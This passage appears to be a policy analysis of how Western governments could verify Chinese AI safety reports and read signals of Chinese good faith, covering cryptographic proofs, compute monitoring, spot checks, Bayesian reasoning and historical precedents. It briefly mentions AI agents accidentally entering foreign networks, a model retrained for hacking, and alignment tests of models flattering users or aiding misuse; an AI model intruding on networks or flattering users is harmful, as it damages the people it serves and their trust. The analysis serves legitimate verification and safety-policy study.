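A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust a chip maker. It is mathematical evidence that a particular model produced a particular answer, and the receiver can check it without seeing the model. But producing the proof takes a lot of calculation. According to *DiFR* (2025), one system needed 803 seconds for each step of a model with 13 billion parameters. A 2,000-token answer would take about 18 days to prove, plus 23 days of preparation. The water-utility test would need many such answers in each of its 50 attempts.

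Faster methods exist, but they give up some secrecy. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method in which the computer records a fingerprint of the whole calculation and then reveals selected parts for checking. On a model with 7 billion parameters, recording the fingerprint took 5.8 milliseconds, while the older system took 388 seconds to prove the same calculation. The checker sees some of the model's weights, which a company guarding an unreleased model may not accept.

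Researchers are also developing proofs of how a developer trained a model, which could show that the tested model came from a declared training run. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) covers models of up to 13 billion parameters, while the leading Chinese open models have hundreds of billions or more. It estimates proving times for complete models by adding up measurements of individual operations on artificial data.

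### Monitoring computing power

The methods described so far examine a model that the developer has agreed to show. To find an undeclared model, inspectors would have to check how all the developer's chips were used. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 AI chips, which can provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the developer can show that declared work used 6.5 million, inspectors still have to account for 700,000, the equivalent of nearly 1,000 chips running all month. Those chip-hours may have gone unused, or the developer may have spent them retraining an undeclared model.

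*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways of checking such accounts. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure physical signs of activity such as power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues expect determined states to be able to get round the technical methods until research advances substantially. Interviews and whistleblower programmes need less preparation, but how well they work depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

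The newest technical work is at an early stage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) offers a schematic design for a device that would record all traffic between a data centre and the outside world. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses the electric current supplied to an H200 chip to check declared workloads, including cases where training was hidden among ordinary user requests. This is a sensible start, but far from an instrument that American inspectors could install in a Chinese data centre.

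| Method | Test ran as described | Right model | Thorough elicitation | No stronger model | What the inspector learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating tests on published weights | Shows whether the score holds up | Yes, for the published version | Yes, through the inspector's own work | No | Nothing secret |
| Visiting evaluators | Largely | Partly | Partly | No | Code, working methods and building security |
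| Sealed hardware | Yes | Yes, if the company also uses it for its service | Partly, if the inspector supplies the methods | No | The score and the hashes |
| Cryptographic proofs | Yes, for small models | Yes, for small models | No | No | The result, and some weights with the faster methods |
| Monitoring computing power | No | Partly | No | Partly | How much work the chips do, and what kind |

### What spot checks would find

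Inspectors could not repeat every test, so they would choose some reports at random to check. Suppose 10% of a large number of reports are false, and repeating the test always exposes a false report. Five checks would then have a 41% chance of exposing at least one false report (1 − 0.9⁵), and 20 checks would have an 88% chance.

A modest programme could therefore reveal widespread cheating. It would be much less likely to catch a company that lied only once, about its most dangerous model. If China submitted 200 reports and inspectors repeated the tests from 20 chosen at random, they would have a 10% chance of checking the false one. They would do better to repeat all the tests on the most capable models and a random sample of the rest.

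Finding no false reports in 20 checks would not prove that all the reports were honest. If 14% were false, inspectors would still have about a 5% chance of getting that result.

The 88% figure optimistically assumes that inspectors recognise every false report when they repeat its tests. If they recognised only half, the probability that 20 checks would find at least one would fall to 64%. Inspectors are likely to miss false reports when the tests are small. If a company reports 10 successes in 50 attempts and an inspector gets 14, chance could easily explain the difference, but it probably could not explain a difference between 100 and 140 successes in 500 attempts. A government that wants checkable reports should therefore ask for more attempts, which takes more computing time but reveals no secrets.

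These calculations apply only to models on the list. If a company has twelve models and reports on eleven, inspectors can repeat all eleven tests and find every report accurate without learning anything about the twelfth.

### Finding a model that nobody declared

The search for a hidden model usually starts with the chips needed to train one. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that hidden computing capacity is the hardest part of an AI agreement to police, and that it gets harder as dangerous models need fewer chips. It cites Epoch AI's attempt to map the world's AI data centres, which found facilities holding 15% of an estimated 20.2 million leading AI chips. Epoch AI attributed about 1.1 million of the chips to China. It looked only for large sites, so a government with spies and satellites could do better.

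Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips. A site just below that limit would hold less than 1% of China's estimated total. In three months at 40% of their top speed, its chips could perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, three times the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. A hidden site of that size could train a serious model, though probably not one that matches the largest American models.

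A company may not need a hidden site. GLM-5.3 got its new hacking skills from further training on the same base model as GLM-5.2, and a laboratory could prepare a more dangerous version of a declared model in the same way. Baker and colleagues designed their methods to oversee thousands of chips working for several months, and a short retraining run could be much smaller. Even a complete map of China's data centres would therefore leave some doubt about what its laboratories had kept back.

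Intelligence agencies can look for the effects of a secret model. Scher and Thiergart expect powerful systems to show up in the economy or the armed forces once people use them widely. But they say that cyber operations and the development of better AI might stay hidden, and these are among the uses that worry Western governments most. A Chinese assurance that no stronger model exists should therefore change Western defensive plans very little.

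### What Beijing could ask in return

Western developers' reports would not pass these checks either. Brundage and colleagues found that, at the end of 2025, most outside testers of leading models had only the same access as ordinary users. Participation was voluntary, assessments were usually one-off, and developers could influence what testers examined and published. A few government institutes and specialist groups had deeper access.

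Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. The lowest, which they consider the best of current practice, is a review of one system that typically takes a few weeks and uses some private information. The next takes months and adds staff interviews and extensive internal documents. Both can find mistakes but are less likely to expose deliberate fraud. The two highest levels aim to detect deception, and the top one would provide "treaty-grade" confirmation, but neither is feasible yet. If Washington demanded treaty-grade confirmation from Z.ai, it would be asking for something no American company could provide.

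American self-reports still deserve more trust than Chinese ones. American employees can resign and speak to journalists, Congress can question executives, and CAISI tests some models before release. A Chinese engineer who exposed a false report to a foreign government would take a far greater personal risk. The Chinese government may give this difference little weight, since the American government and American AI companies could also agree to keep a militarily useful model secret.

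China also starts at a disadvantage, because Western testers can download its open models while the leading American models are closed. It could reasonably ask for something in return, and Bessent said in his November speech that he wanted a relationship based on "balance and reciprocity", according to The Straits Times. If American evaluators visited a laboratory in Beijing, China would expect its own evaluators to visit one in San Francisco. To arrange that visit, the US government would need the company's consent or a new law, and Trump has publicly opposed international control of AI. The company would also have to show an unreleased model to people it suspects of copying its released models.

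An account with a strict limit on use would be easier to offer. A Chinese institute could run all 41 tasks of ExploitBench on a released American model in at most 12,300 exchanges, less than 0.1% of the number that Anthropic says three Chinese companies obtained through fake accounts. The limit would make the account nearly useless for copying the model's general abilities. But the answers would include attempts at working attacks, so an American company would probably keep its safeguards on. The Chinese testers would then learn more about the safeguards than about what the model can do without them.

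## What evidence of Chinese good faith should change minds

Inspectors could check only part of what China might report about its models, so Western governments would have to judge the rest by China's behavior. George Chen of The Asia Group told Lim and Kok that the substance of the AI talks "will come only after mutual trust is built". Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told them that an alert system does not need strategic trust, because it is based on vulnerabilities both countries share. Sun is right about incident notices, because the victim can compare them with its own logs. But Chen's condition applies to reports on unreleased models, so someone has to say what would build that trust.

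Good faith here means Chinese authorities would accept a real disadvantage to reduce dangers China shares with the United States, even when nobody forces them to. China could meet this standard and still spy on the United States and try to win the AI race.

### Promises that cost something

Any government can say it favours safe AI, including one that plans to ignore safety. Political scientists therefore look for costly signals, which are actions whose costs would deter an insincere party but not a sincere one. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) describes two kinds. Leaders can tie their hands by making a public commitment that audiences at home will punish them for breaking. They can also sink costs by taking an action that is costly at the outset, such as mobilising troops. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind, and on average they do better by tying their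 hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war.

Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* adds instalment costs, which the sender incurs later, and reducible costs, which it incurs at the start but can partly recover. In his experiments, all four mechanisms could make a sender more credible when the costs were high, and reducible costs could do so even when they were low. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, applied the four mechanisms to AI. The last column of the table below adds invented Chinese equivalents.

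| Mechanism | When the sender pays | CSET's example | What China could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test models | Xi promises publicly that no developer will release a model in the red zone |
| Sunk costs | At once, whatever happens later | Investment in test facilities | Build a secure centre for biological trials |
| Instalment costs | Later, often repeatedly | Sustained verification | Admit foreign evaluators every quarter |
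| Reducible costs | At once, with some of it recoverable | Investment in more interpretable models | Fund models that inspectors can understand and engineers can repair more easily |

Most signaling theory grew out of the study of threats, and promises to cooperate are harder to make credible. Yoder (2026) explains in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that a signal needs to penalize only a dishonest sender. Tying hands, or making a promise that would be punished if broken, is ideal because a leader who keeps the promise faces no penalty. But it works only if someone is willing to punish a leader who breaks the promise. Yoder cites experiments in which the public punished broken assurances to a rival less than broken threats, or not at all. A Chinese leader who quietly dropped a promise to Washington about AI testing would therefore have little to fear at home, and an American president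 who dropped one to Beijing might even gain votes.

A second difficulty is that a rising state has good reason to cooperate while it is weak, whatever it plans to do later. Yoder gives the example of China in the early 2000s, which worked within American-led institutions. Observers noted that a hostile China would have done the same to avoid containment and keep its economy growing. China is in a similar position now, because it is short of chips and months behind in AI.

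*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) calls this the power shift problem and adds a "type shift" problem, in which leaders change and so do their aims. The paper discusses American promises, but the reasoning applies equally to Chinese ones. Good conduct in 2026 is evidence about a China that trails the United States and is led by Xi. It would be much weaker evidence if a Chinese laboratory took the lead, and Western governments would then need to reassess it.

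Yoder also gives reasons why a sincere state might not signal at all. Cooperation can leave the state exposed, and the state may let a stronger one pay for something they both want. If CAISI and UK AISI already test every important Chinese open-weight model and publish the results, a sincere official in Beijing might see little reason to pay for the same work. The absence of a costly signal is therefore only weak evidence of bad faith.

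The most convincing concessions hurt the side making them more than the side receiving them. A ban on publishing the weights of very dangerous models would be one, since Chinese developers rely on open releases and the leading American laboratories mostly keep their models closed. China's acceptance of such a ban would be substantial evidence of good faith, but even a sincere China might refuse because the ban would hurt its developers more.

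### How far a piece of evidence should move a belief

A Chinese action is evidence of good faith to the extent that it would be more likely if China were sincere than if it were not. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the first probability by the second. When the ratio is near 1, an observer learns almost nothing about China's sincerity from the action, however welcome it is.

Suppose an official thinks there is a 30% chance that China is sincere. Out of 100 possible Chinas, then, 30 are sincere and 70 are not. China now signs a declaration on AI safety. If 95% of the sincere Chinas and 85% of the others would sign it, then 88 would sign, of which 28.5 are sincere, so her estimate rises to 32%.

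Suppose that a leading Chinese model fails a dangerous-capability test, outside testers reproduce the failure, and the developer withholds the model. If this would happen in 40% of the sincere Chinas and 5% of the others, that leaves 12 sincere Chinas and 3.5 others, and her belief that China is sincere rises to 77%. All the percentages are illustrative, including those for the other three events in the table.

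| What happens | Chance if sincere | Chance if not | Likelihood ratio | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China signs a declaration | 95% | 85% | 1.1 | 32% |
| China refuses to sign it | 5% | 15% | 0.33 | 12.5% |
| A flagship model is withheld after a failed test that outsiders reproduce | 40% | 5% | 8 | 77% |
| The same, but no outsider can reproduce the test | 40% | 25% | 1.6 | 41% |
| The flagship model comes out despite the failed test | 60% | 95% | 0.63 | 21% |

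The official would learn much more from a refusal to sign than from a signature, which is a reason to keep asking for declarations even though they prove little. The fourth row shows the value of outside checking. Without it, an insincere company could announce that a mediocre model was too dangerous to publish, so such an announcement would move her belief by 11 percentage points instead of 47.

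The understanding on military AI that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen is close to the first row. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it or decided which operations count as major. An army that intended to let software choose its targets could have agreed to it just as easily.

A declaration is weak evidence of good faith, and ten should count for little more than one, because a government prepared to sign one insincere text will usually sign the next. Treating the ten as independent would wrongly raise the official's belief from 30% to 57%.

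People who agree on the ratios can still end up far apart. After the reproduced failure and the withheld model, a sceptic who began at 5% would be at 30%, and an advocate who began at 60% would be at 92%. At 30%, the sceptic could still reasonably refuse to rely on a Chinese report. Writing down their percentages before the event would help both of them, because afterwards the advocate will be tempted to say that only a sincere China would have acted this way, and the sceptic will be tempted to say that China would have done the same whether or not it was sincere.

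### Commercial hacking after 2015

China's record on comparable promises gives some idea of what the real percentages might be. One such promise was Xi's September 2015 agreement with President Obama on the cyber theft of trade secrets. Nine months later, the American security firm FireEye published a review of 72 groups it suspected of working from China or for Chinese state interests.

The groups had carried out 262 successful attacks since early 2013, 182 of them on American organisations, according to SecurityWeek. FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) reported that FireEye saw more than 70 intrusions in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016. *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016), a Reuters report published by Fortune, said China appeared to be keeping its word.

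The timing weakens that conclusion. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) puts the start of the decline in mid-2014, more than a year before the 2015 agreement. It suggests several causes, including Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces, his campaign against officials who used state resources for private ends, public exposure of Chinese hacking, and American pressure. In May 2014 the Justice Department indicted five Chinese military officers, and in the weeks before the 2015 summit the press reported that Obama was preparing sanctions. A government that cared only about avoiding sanctions would also have cut back, so the fall in hacking is weak evidence of sincerity.

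The hacking also continued, and the improvement lasted about three years at best. FireEye found that 13 groups broke into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016. In late 2018, according to FreightWaves' *USTR*, Robert Joyce of the National Security Agency reported a "resurgence" of Chinese hacking and attempted theft, sometimes by the government itself. The United States and China were in a trade war by then.

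Outside monitoring contributed a lot here. In 2013 Mandiant, a security firm that FireEye later bought, traced years of corporate theft to a specific Chinese army unit, which made it easier for Washington to confront Beijing in public. Private firms could later count intrusions without asking China, and MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* reports that intelligence officials quietly confirmed the decline. But FireEye could count only the intrusions it learned of through its customers and investigations, so its figures would have looked much the same if hackers had learned to hide better instead of stopping.

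### A banned gas over eastern China

CFC-11 is a gas that manufacturers once used to make insulating foam, and it damages the ozone layer. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, China and other developing countries had to end production by 2010. China reported that it had done so early. The amount in the air should then have fallen faster and faster as old foam and equipment released what was left.

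In May 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported in *Nature* that atmospheric levels of CFC-11, a banned ozone-depleting gas, were falling more slowly than before. Annual global emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or roughly a quarter, since 2012, and the increase most likely came from East Asia. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then approached Chinese foam makers and reported that 18 companies in ten provinces had admitted using the gas. A year later, scientists used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Emissions there were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, enough to explain at least 40% to 60% of the global rise.

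Chinese officials at first doubted that illegal foam-making could account for so much gas. But they inspected factories and shut down illegal producers, and in 2020 a court in Zhejiang jailed the head of a foam company for ten months. Measurements from the same foreign stations showed that emissions from eastern China fell to about 5,000 tonnes in 2019, below their level before the rise.

This is the most encouraging of the three cases. The violators seem to have been small companies cheating the state, which eventually enforced its promise against them. An AI developer that published a model against the rules would present Beijing with a similar problem. But China gave up little by enforcing the CFC-11 ban, because foam makers had a legal substitute at a somewhat higher price and no ministry regarded the gas as a strategic technology. Beijing would find it much harder to punish DeepSeek.

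Foreign monitoring provided nearly all the detection of the rise in CFC-11 emissions. It also made China's correction credible, which Beijing's own assurances could not have done. But detection was slow, since emissions began to rise around 2012 and the first paper reporting it appeared in 2018. A comparable breach in AI would span several generations of models in six years.

### The first weeks of COVID-19

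The International Health Regulations require a country to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of judging that an outbreak may be an international emergency. On 31 December 2019, Wuhan's health commission published a notice about 27 cases of pneumonia. WHO's office in China found the notice on the commission's website, asked for details on 1 January and received them on 3 January.

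Chinese scientists sequenced the Covid-19 virus quickly, but the authorities restricted what laboratories could publish. Zhang Yongzhen's team in Shanghai had the genome on 5 January 2020. An Australian colleague posted it online on 11 January with Zhang's agreement, and the next day officials closed Zhang's laboratory for "rectification". The delay of about a week and the scientists' decision to end it both mattered, because vaccine developers started work from the published sequence within days.

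The official case count was also far too low. By 17 January other countries had found three infected travellers from Wuhan, while China had reported about 40 cases. Researchers at Imperial College London used the three travellers to estimate the true number. Wuhan's airport served a population of about 19 million, and about 3,300 passengers flew abroad from it each day. If an infected person could have travelled undetected for ten days, the chance of any one case turning up abroad was 3,300 × 10 ÷ 19 million, or about 1 in 575. Three cases abroad therefore implied around 1,700 in Wuhan. The range was wide, from about 400 to 4,500, but even the low end was ten times the official count. On 20 January, China confirmed that the virus was spreading between people.

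Outsiders could not make up for everything China withheld about Covid-19. When a WHO team visited Wuhan in early 2021, it asked for the raw data on 174 early patients but received only summaries, and no foreign laboratory could reconstruct the records.

This case should count heavily against relying on China to give prompt notice of an embarrassing event. It is weaker evidence of a plan to deceive other countries, since local officials in Wuhan also had reasons to hide bad news from Beijing. Either way, the warning reaches foreign governments late. The same could happen after an AI accident if a company's engineers understood the problem on the first day but their superiors argued for a week about who may disclose it.

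The three cases suggest that China's promises deserve most confidence when foreigners can measure the result and China gives up little by complying. Anyone can test a published model, just as anyone can sample the gas. The tests a company ran on an unreleased model are harder for outsiders to check, like the records in Wuhan. Three well-known episodes are not a fair sample of Chinese conduct, however, because promises that China keeps quietly attract much less attention.

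### Six things to watch for

*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) proposes judging signals from AI developers partly by their "fakeability", meaning how easily a developer could send the signal without doing what it stands for. The table applies that idea to six kinds of Chinese conduct. A low weight means a likelihood ratio below 2, a moderate weight 2 to 5, and a high weight more than 5. The weights are judgements, like the percentages above.

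| Conduct | Weight | How it could be faked | Had it happened by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing unfavourable results | Low | Publish mild failings, or danger scores that double as advertising | Yes, by state-backed testers and a few companies |
| Delaying a release | Low for two weeks; high for an open-ended delay to a flagship model | Blame safety for a delay with another cause | Partly: Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks |
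| Admitting outside evaluators before release | High | Show them a tamer version of the model | No known case involving a Western government body |
| Reporting an incident promptly | Moderate; high if the victim had noticed nothing | Report trivial incidents, or call a deliberate attack an accident | No known case |
| Answering the channel in a crisis | Low if China answers; high, against China, if it does not | Pick up the phone and say nothing useful | Not yet tested |
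| Punishing a violator | Moderate; high if the violator is a leading company | Punish a small firm, or use safety as a pretext | No known case over dangerous capabilities |

Unfavourable results get a low weight as evidence of good faith, mainly because the testers who publish them don't suffer the consequences. When Shanghai AI Laboratory reports that most of the models it tested pose biological or chemical risks, it mostly embarrasses other developers. A company that published a damaging result about its own flagship model in the month of its stock-market listing would deserve more credit.

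An answered call is weak evidence of good faith because even a hostile government wants to avoid an accidental war. Suppose a sincere China would answer 90% of the time and an insincere one 50%. An answer would raise the official's belief that China is sincere from 30% to 44%, while silence would lower it to 8%. The Chinese military left a call unanswered in 2023, but that call was about a balloon and used a different line, so it is weaker evidence about the AI channel. It is still a reason not to set the 50% any higher.

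It also matters who makes the sacrifice. Z.ai's delay is evidence about Z.ai, and perhaps about its competitors. Only the last two rows test the Chinese state directly. CSET warns that companies and governments may judge the cost of a signal differently. In China, two weeks without a release may be a real sacrifice for a company with investors to please, while the ministry that supervises it loses nothing.

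Signals of good faith also lose value over time. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* notes that their meaning can shift as people respond to perverse incentives. If Western governments praised every two-week launch delay, Chinese developers would soon build such delays into their schedules. An open-ended delay would remain a useful signal for longer, because an insincere company could not imitate it without losing customers.

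Even when a cooperative act is real, its motive can be hard to read. Yoder observes that a state trying to mislead its rival will present its cooperative acts as addressing the issue the rival cares about most. If Beijing stops a company from publishing a powerful model, it may be protecting the world from hackers or keeping valuable technology from competitors. The ban should count for much less as evidence of sincerity if the company can still sell the model's hacking capabilities to customers at home.

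Of the six, a visit by foreign evaluators before a model's release would be the most informative that China could arrange at short notice. It would be even stronger evidence if the evaluators found a problem and the company then changed its plans. No such visit had become public by early December.

### What should move an advocate towards refusal

Supporters of an exchange rarely say what would make them give it up. Any of the following should lower their confidence considerably:

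- Private test material turns up in a Chinese model. Testers can place a different random string in each copy of a file, and a model that can complete the string has almost certainly trained on that copy.
- A Chinese report on an unreleased model turns out to be false once the weights are public, by a wider margin than chance allows.
- Chinese authorities learn that one of their country's AI agents is inside a foreign network, and they say nothing.
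- A developer publishes a model that failed a test both governments recognise, and no Chinese authority responds.
- Beijing suspends the incident channel over an unrelated quarrel, such as an American visit to Taiwan.
- The Chinese delegation again contains no technical staff and asks only for relief from export controls, as the Americans say happened in Geneva.
- Beijing forbids its laboratories to discuss safety findings with foreigners.

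Concealing an incident would be among the most serious signs of bad faith. If a sincere China would do it 10% of the time, through confusion or a frightened official, and an insincere one 60% of the time, an advocate of engagement who began 60% confident in China's sincerity would fall to 20%. Suspending the channel would be harder to interpret. China has broken off talks in protest before, including some that it probably valued, so a suspension would be weaker evidence about its sincerity than about whether anyone can rely on the channel, which may be the more important question.

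Z.ai's decision to take down its public list of vulnerabilities and leave future findings to state databases may already be a small precedent for the last item. One such decision is weak evidence, because governments everywhere restrict information about unpatched flaws. A general ban on discussing test results would be much stronger evidence.

Some bad news should hardly affect estimates of Chinese good faith. Chinese intelligence services will go on spying on American laboratories whether or not Beijing is sincere about preventing a pandemic, just as American services will go on spying on Chinese ones. Copying American models through fake accounts is likewise compatible with wanting those models to be safe. Both matter greatly for deciding what to share, because they show that Chinese actors will take or copy anything useful they can reach. Kimmel concedes that critics make fair points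 about distillation and China's slow enforcement of earlier cyber and trade commitments, but he doesn't think these problems make cooperation on safety hopeless.

### What Beijing could fairly ask of the West

China's analysts can apply the same reasoning to the United States and should give American declarations little weight too. Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that concrete action was the key to maintaining momentum in relations, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Beijing can hardly object if Washington holds both countries to that standard.

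The West would lose little by granting several of Xiao's requests. One is that neither government impose new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before talks. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China threatened countermeasures. Because the presidents meet every few weeks, a ban on new measures before each meeting would be almost a permanent freeze, which Washington should refuse. It could still agree to announce routine rules on fixed dates, so that nobody mistakes them for a message about the talks.

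Xiao also wants safe places for researchers to meet, online or in third countries, and an assurance that taking part will not make later travel harder. This is fair, because a Chinese engineer who is refused a visa after discussing a failed test will not discuss another, and her colleagues will become warier too. Western governments would still have to screen visitors for espionage, but they could tell participants in advance what will count against them, and Chinese authorities should do the same for American researchers.

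Beijing could reasonably expect prompt notice when an American AI agent enters a Chinese network. Judging by the incidents of 2026, American companies are at least as likely as Chinese ones to have such an accident, so the United States may face this test first. If it reported an embarrassing intrusion within a day, before China had noticed, it would give China the kind of evidence of good faith that it wants from Beijing.

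The hardest request would concern what the United States intends to do with a large lead. Patell and Guest examine the fear that very powerful AI would let Washington threaten other states' survival, which might tempt a rival to attack first. They propose that the United States, for its own sake, show restraint by making it credible that it would not use AI this way. A president could publicly promise to respect other countries' sovereignty. They also discuss writing respect for sovereignty into the specifications that guide how AI models behave, and changing the government's internal procedures for using such systems.

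They admit that such a promise would be very hard to believe if American dominance were certain, because the gains from breaking it could outweigh almost any penalty. They think the promise is easier to believe when a rival is unsure whether such dominance is possible, or whether Washington would abuse it. Modest reassurance might then be enough to keep the rival from making a desperate decision.

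Beijing may want assurances about American companies as well as the government. After DeepMind's AlphaGo mastered Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power, according to research that Patell and Guest cite. Western officials tend to see Z.ai and DeepSeek as extensions of Chinese state power. Each government could fairly ask the other to state in writing which of its agencies may use a developer's unreleased models, and for what. Neither could check the answer, so it would count for about as much as a declaration, but a refusal to answer would be informative.

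## Judging three proposals from start to finish

Most evidence of Chinese good faith will come only after an exchange has begun, so Western governments have to judge the first proposals without it. An official can start by writing down who would give what to whom, and what would happen without the exchange. The official can then list the expected gains and harms, the protections, and the events that would end the exchange.

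### Turning a proposal into an estimate

Leaders often leave the content of a proposal undefined. When reporters in Shenzhen asked Trump what minimum safeguards for AI would mean, he replied that he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. Nobody can judge a proposal that vague. An official can estimate the results if, for example, CAISI offers CAICT, the think tank under China's industry ministry, a written rule on when to test a model and how to report the result, and asks for CAICT's own rule in return.

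The main alternative to such a trade is publication. In July 2026 NAAIMES, the international network of testing institutes, published its first guidance for outside testers, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which anyone in Beijing can download. It explains how to choose a test, bring out a model's abilities, and record every change to the prompts, and it advises keeping test questions or answers private so that models can't train on them. The guidance doesn't cover trials with human participants or the special problems of testing agents, though it refers readers to other public documents on both. Talks could add most on those two subjects. Kimmel suggests that governments hold a public consultation asking companies and researchers which safety efforts would be less successful without the other country's government. The answers would help show where publication is enough.

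The gain and cost can then go into one formula:

Net value = a·u·s·H − (q·m·V + K)

- a is the chance that a Chinese developer adopts the method because of the exchange, over and above the chance that it would have adopted a published version.
- u is the chance that the method reveals a danger the developer's own tests would have missed.
- s is the chance that the developer or the Chinese state acts on the finding.
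- H is the harm that this action avoids.
- q is the chance that someone reuses the material to improve a model.
- m is the number of months of American lead that such reuse would cost.
- V is the value of one month of lead.
- K is the political cost.

H, V and K have to be in the same unit, such as dollars. Nobody can estimate H or V with confidence, but if K is zero, an official needs only their ratio. The exchange is then worthwhile when V/H is less than (a·u·s)/(q·m).

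The inputs below are illustrative. They are lower than the 40%, 30% and 50% used earlier to show how the steps multiply, because they count only what an exchange adds to public material. In all three cases s is 0.4, since a developer's reasons for holding a model back depend little on where the test came from. The formula counts only the benefit of safer Chinese models, so a government that also expects earlier warning has to add that gain separately.

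### A testing procedure

Suppose CAISI's rule is that developers should repeat their dangerous-capability tests after the last round of training. If a leading Chinese developer has a 10% chance of following the rule after publication alone, and talks would raise this to 30%, a is 0.2. Z.ai and some others already test their finished models, so the rule would seldom expose anything new, and u is 0.08. The chance that the exchange makes a given release safer is then 0.2 × 0.08 × 0.4, or 0.64%.

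A developer learns almost nothing about building models from a rule about timing, so q is 0.05 and m is 0.1 months, or three days. The expected loss is 0.005 months of lead, or less than four hours. The exchange is a net benefit if a month of lead is worth less than 1.28 H.

Doubling a, u or s doubles that limit, and doubling q or m halves it, so the most uncertain input affects the result most. For a procedure, that input is u. If nearly all leading Chinese developers already test after the last round, u might be 0.02 and the limit only 0.32 H. If several stop testing earlier, u might be 0.2 and the limit 3.2 H. CAISI could narrow this range before any meeting by reading the developers' model cards and asking each company when it last tested.

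### An automated cyber test environment

Suppose Beijing asks for a private simulated network with its scoring program. A Chinese developer would be glad to run it, so *a* is 0.3. But Z.ai already uses public cyber benchmarks, so one more environment would rarely reveal a danger the company had missed, and *u* is 0.1. The chance of a safer release is 1.2%, nearly twice as high as for the procedure.

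However, the developer could also train its model on the network. If q is 0.5 and m is 0.25 months (about a week), the expected loss is 0.125 months, or almost four days of lead. That is 25 times the loss from the procedure. The exchange is worthwhile only if a month of lead is worth less than 0.096 H.

The value of m matters most here. A single network might save a developer half a day (m = 0.02), which would raise the limit to 1.2 H, close to the limit for the procedure. A program that generates thousands of networks might save a month (m = 1), which would lower the limit to 0.024 H. An official who gets this request should have engineers estimate m before anyone works on the other inputs.

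A protection can also change the answer. If the Chinese developer could run the test only on sealed hardware that hid the network from the developer, q might fall from 0.5 to 0.05 and the limit would rise to 0.96 H. But the published demonstration of such hardware used a far smaller model, so this is an option for later.

### Formats to copy

Testers who want to compare results without handing over their best material can copy two existing formats. One comes from a pilot that the American, British and Singaporean institutes led before the International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in November 2024. The network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes the pilot as a "proof-of-concept".

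*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the network's third exercise, which tested AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain the work on cyberattacks. The listed participants also included Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya and South Korea, but not the United States. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cyber tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

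The participants took most of their tasks from public collections and did not name the models in their report. They cared more about learning how to test agents than about which model did best. In the cyber tests, they varied one setting at a time, such as the prompt, the number of attempts or the amount of text the model could produce.

Some of the findings would be useful to any tester. Making up to about five attempts made the measured success rate more certain, but further attempts helped little. Doubling one model's text allowance made almost no difference, even though the model had used up its allowance in about 81% of its failed attempts on the harder collection. On the easier collection, another model solved 45 of 79 tasks in some attempts but not in others. A single run per task, which Z.ai used for two of its cyber benchmarks, is therefore weak evidence about any one task, though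 an average over hundreds of tasks is more stable.

Chinese testers could join an exercise like this without receiving anything secret. A Chinese institute could run and check the existing Mandarin version of the fraud tests, one of eight translations from English. Leaving out the models' names would also make it harder for Washington to use a bad result as grounds for sanctions. Taking part would not require the two governments to share the same aims. Even among allies in the network, CAISI will "advocate for U.S. interests", according to its parent agency, NIST (2026).

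The other format comes from two competing companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, which each ran their own internal tests on the other's public models in June and early July 2025. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) explain in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* that both companies relaxed some outer safety filters for the tests and, to avoid serious misunderstandings, exchanged results before publishing them. The tests mostly concerned how models tend to behave, such as whether they flatter users or help with misuse.

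Neither company claimed that the comparison was exact. Anthropic had to leave out one of OpenAI's strongest models because its testing software did not work well with that model. OpenAI (2025) found that Anthropic's models looked weaker in one test of resistance to manipulation until OpenAI allowed for mistakes by the automatic grader. If two governments published such a score before checking it with each other, they could easily start a quarrel over a software error.

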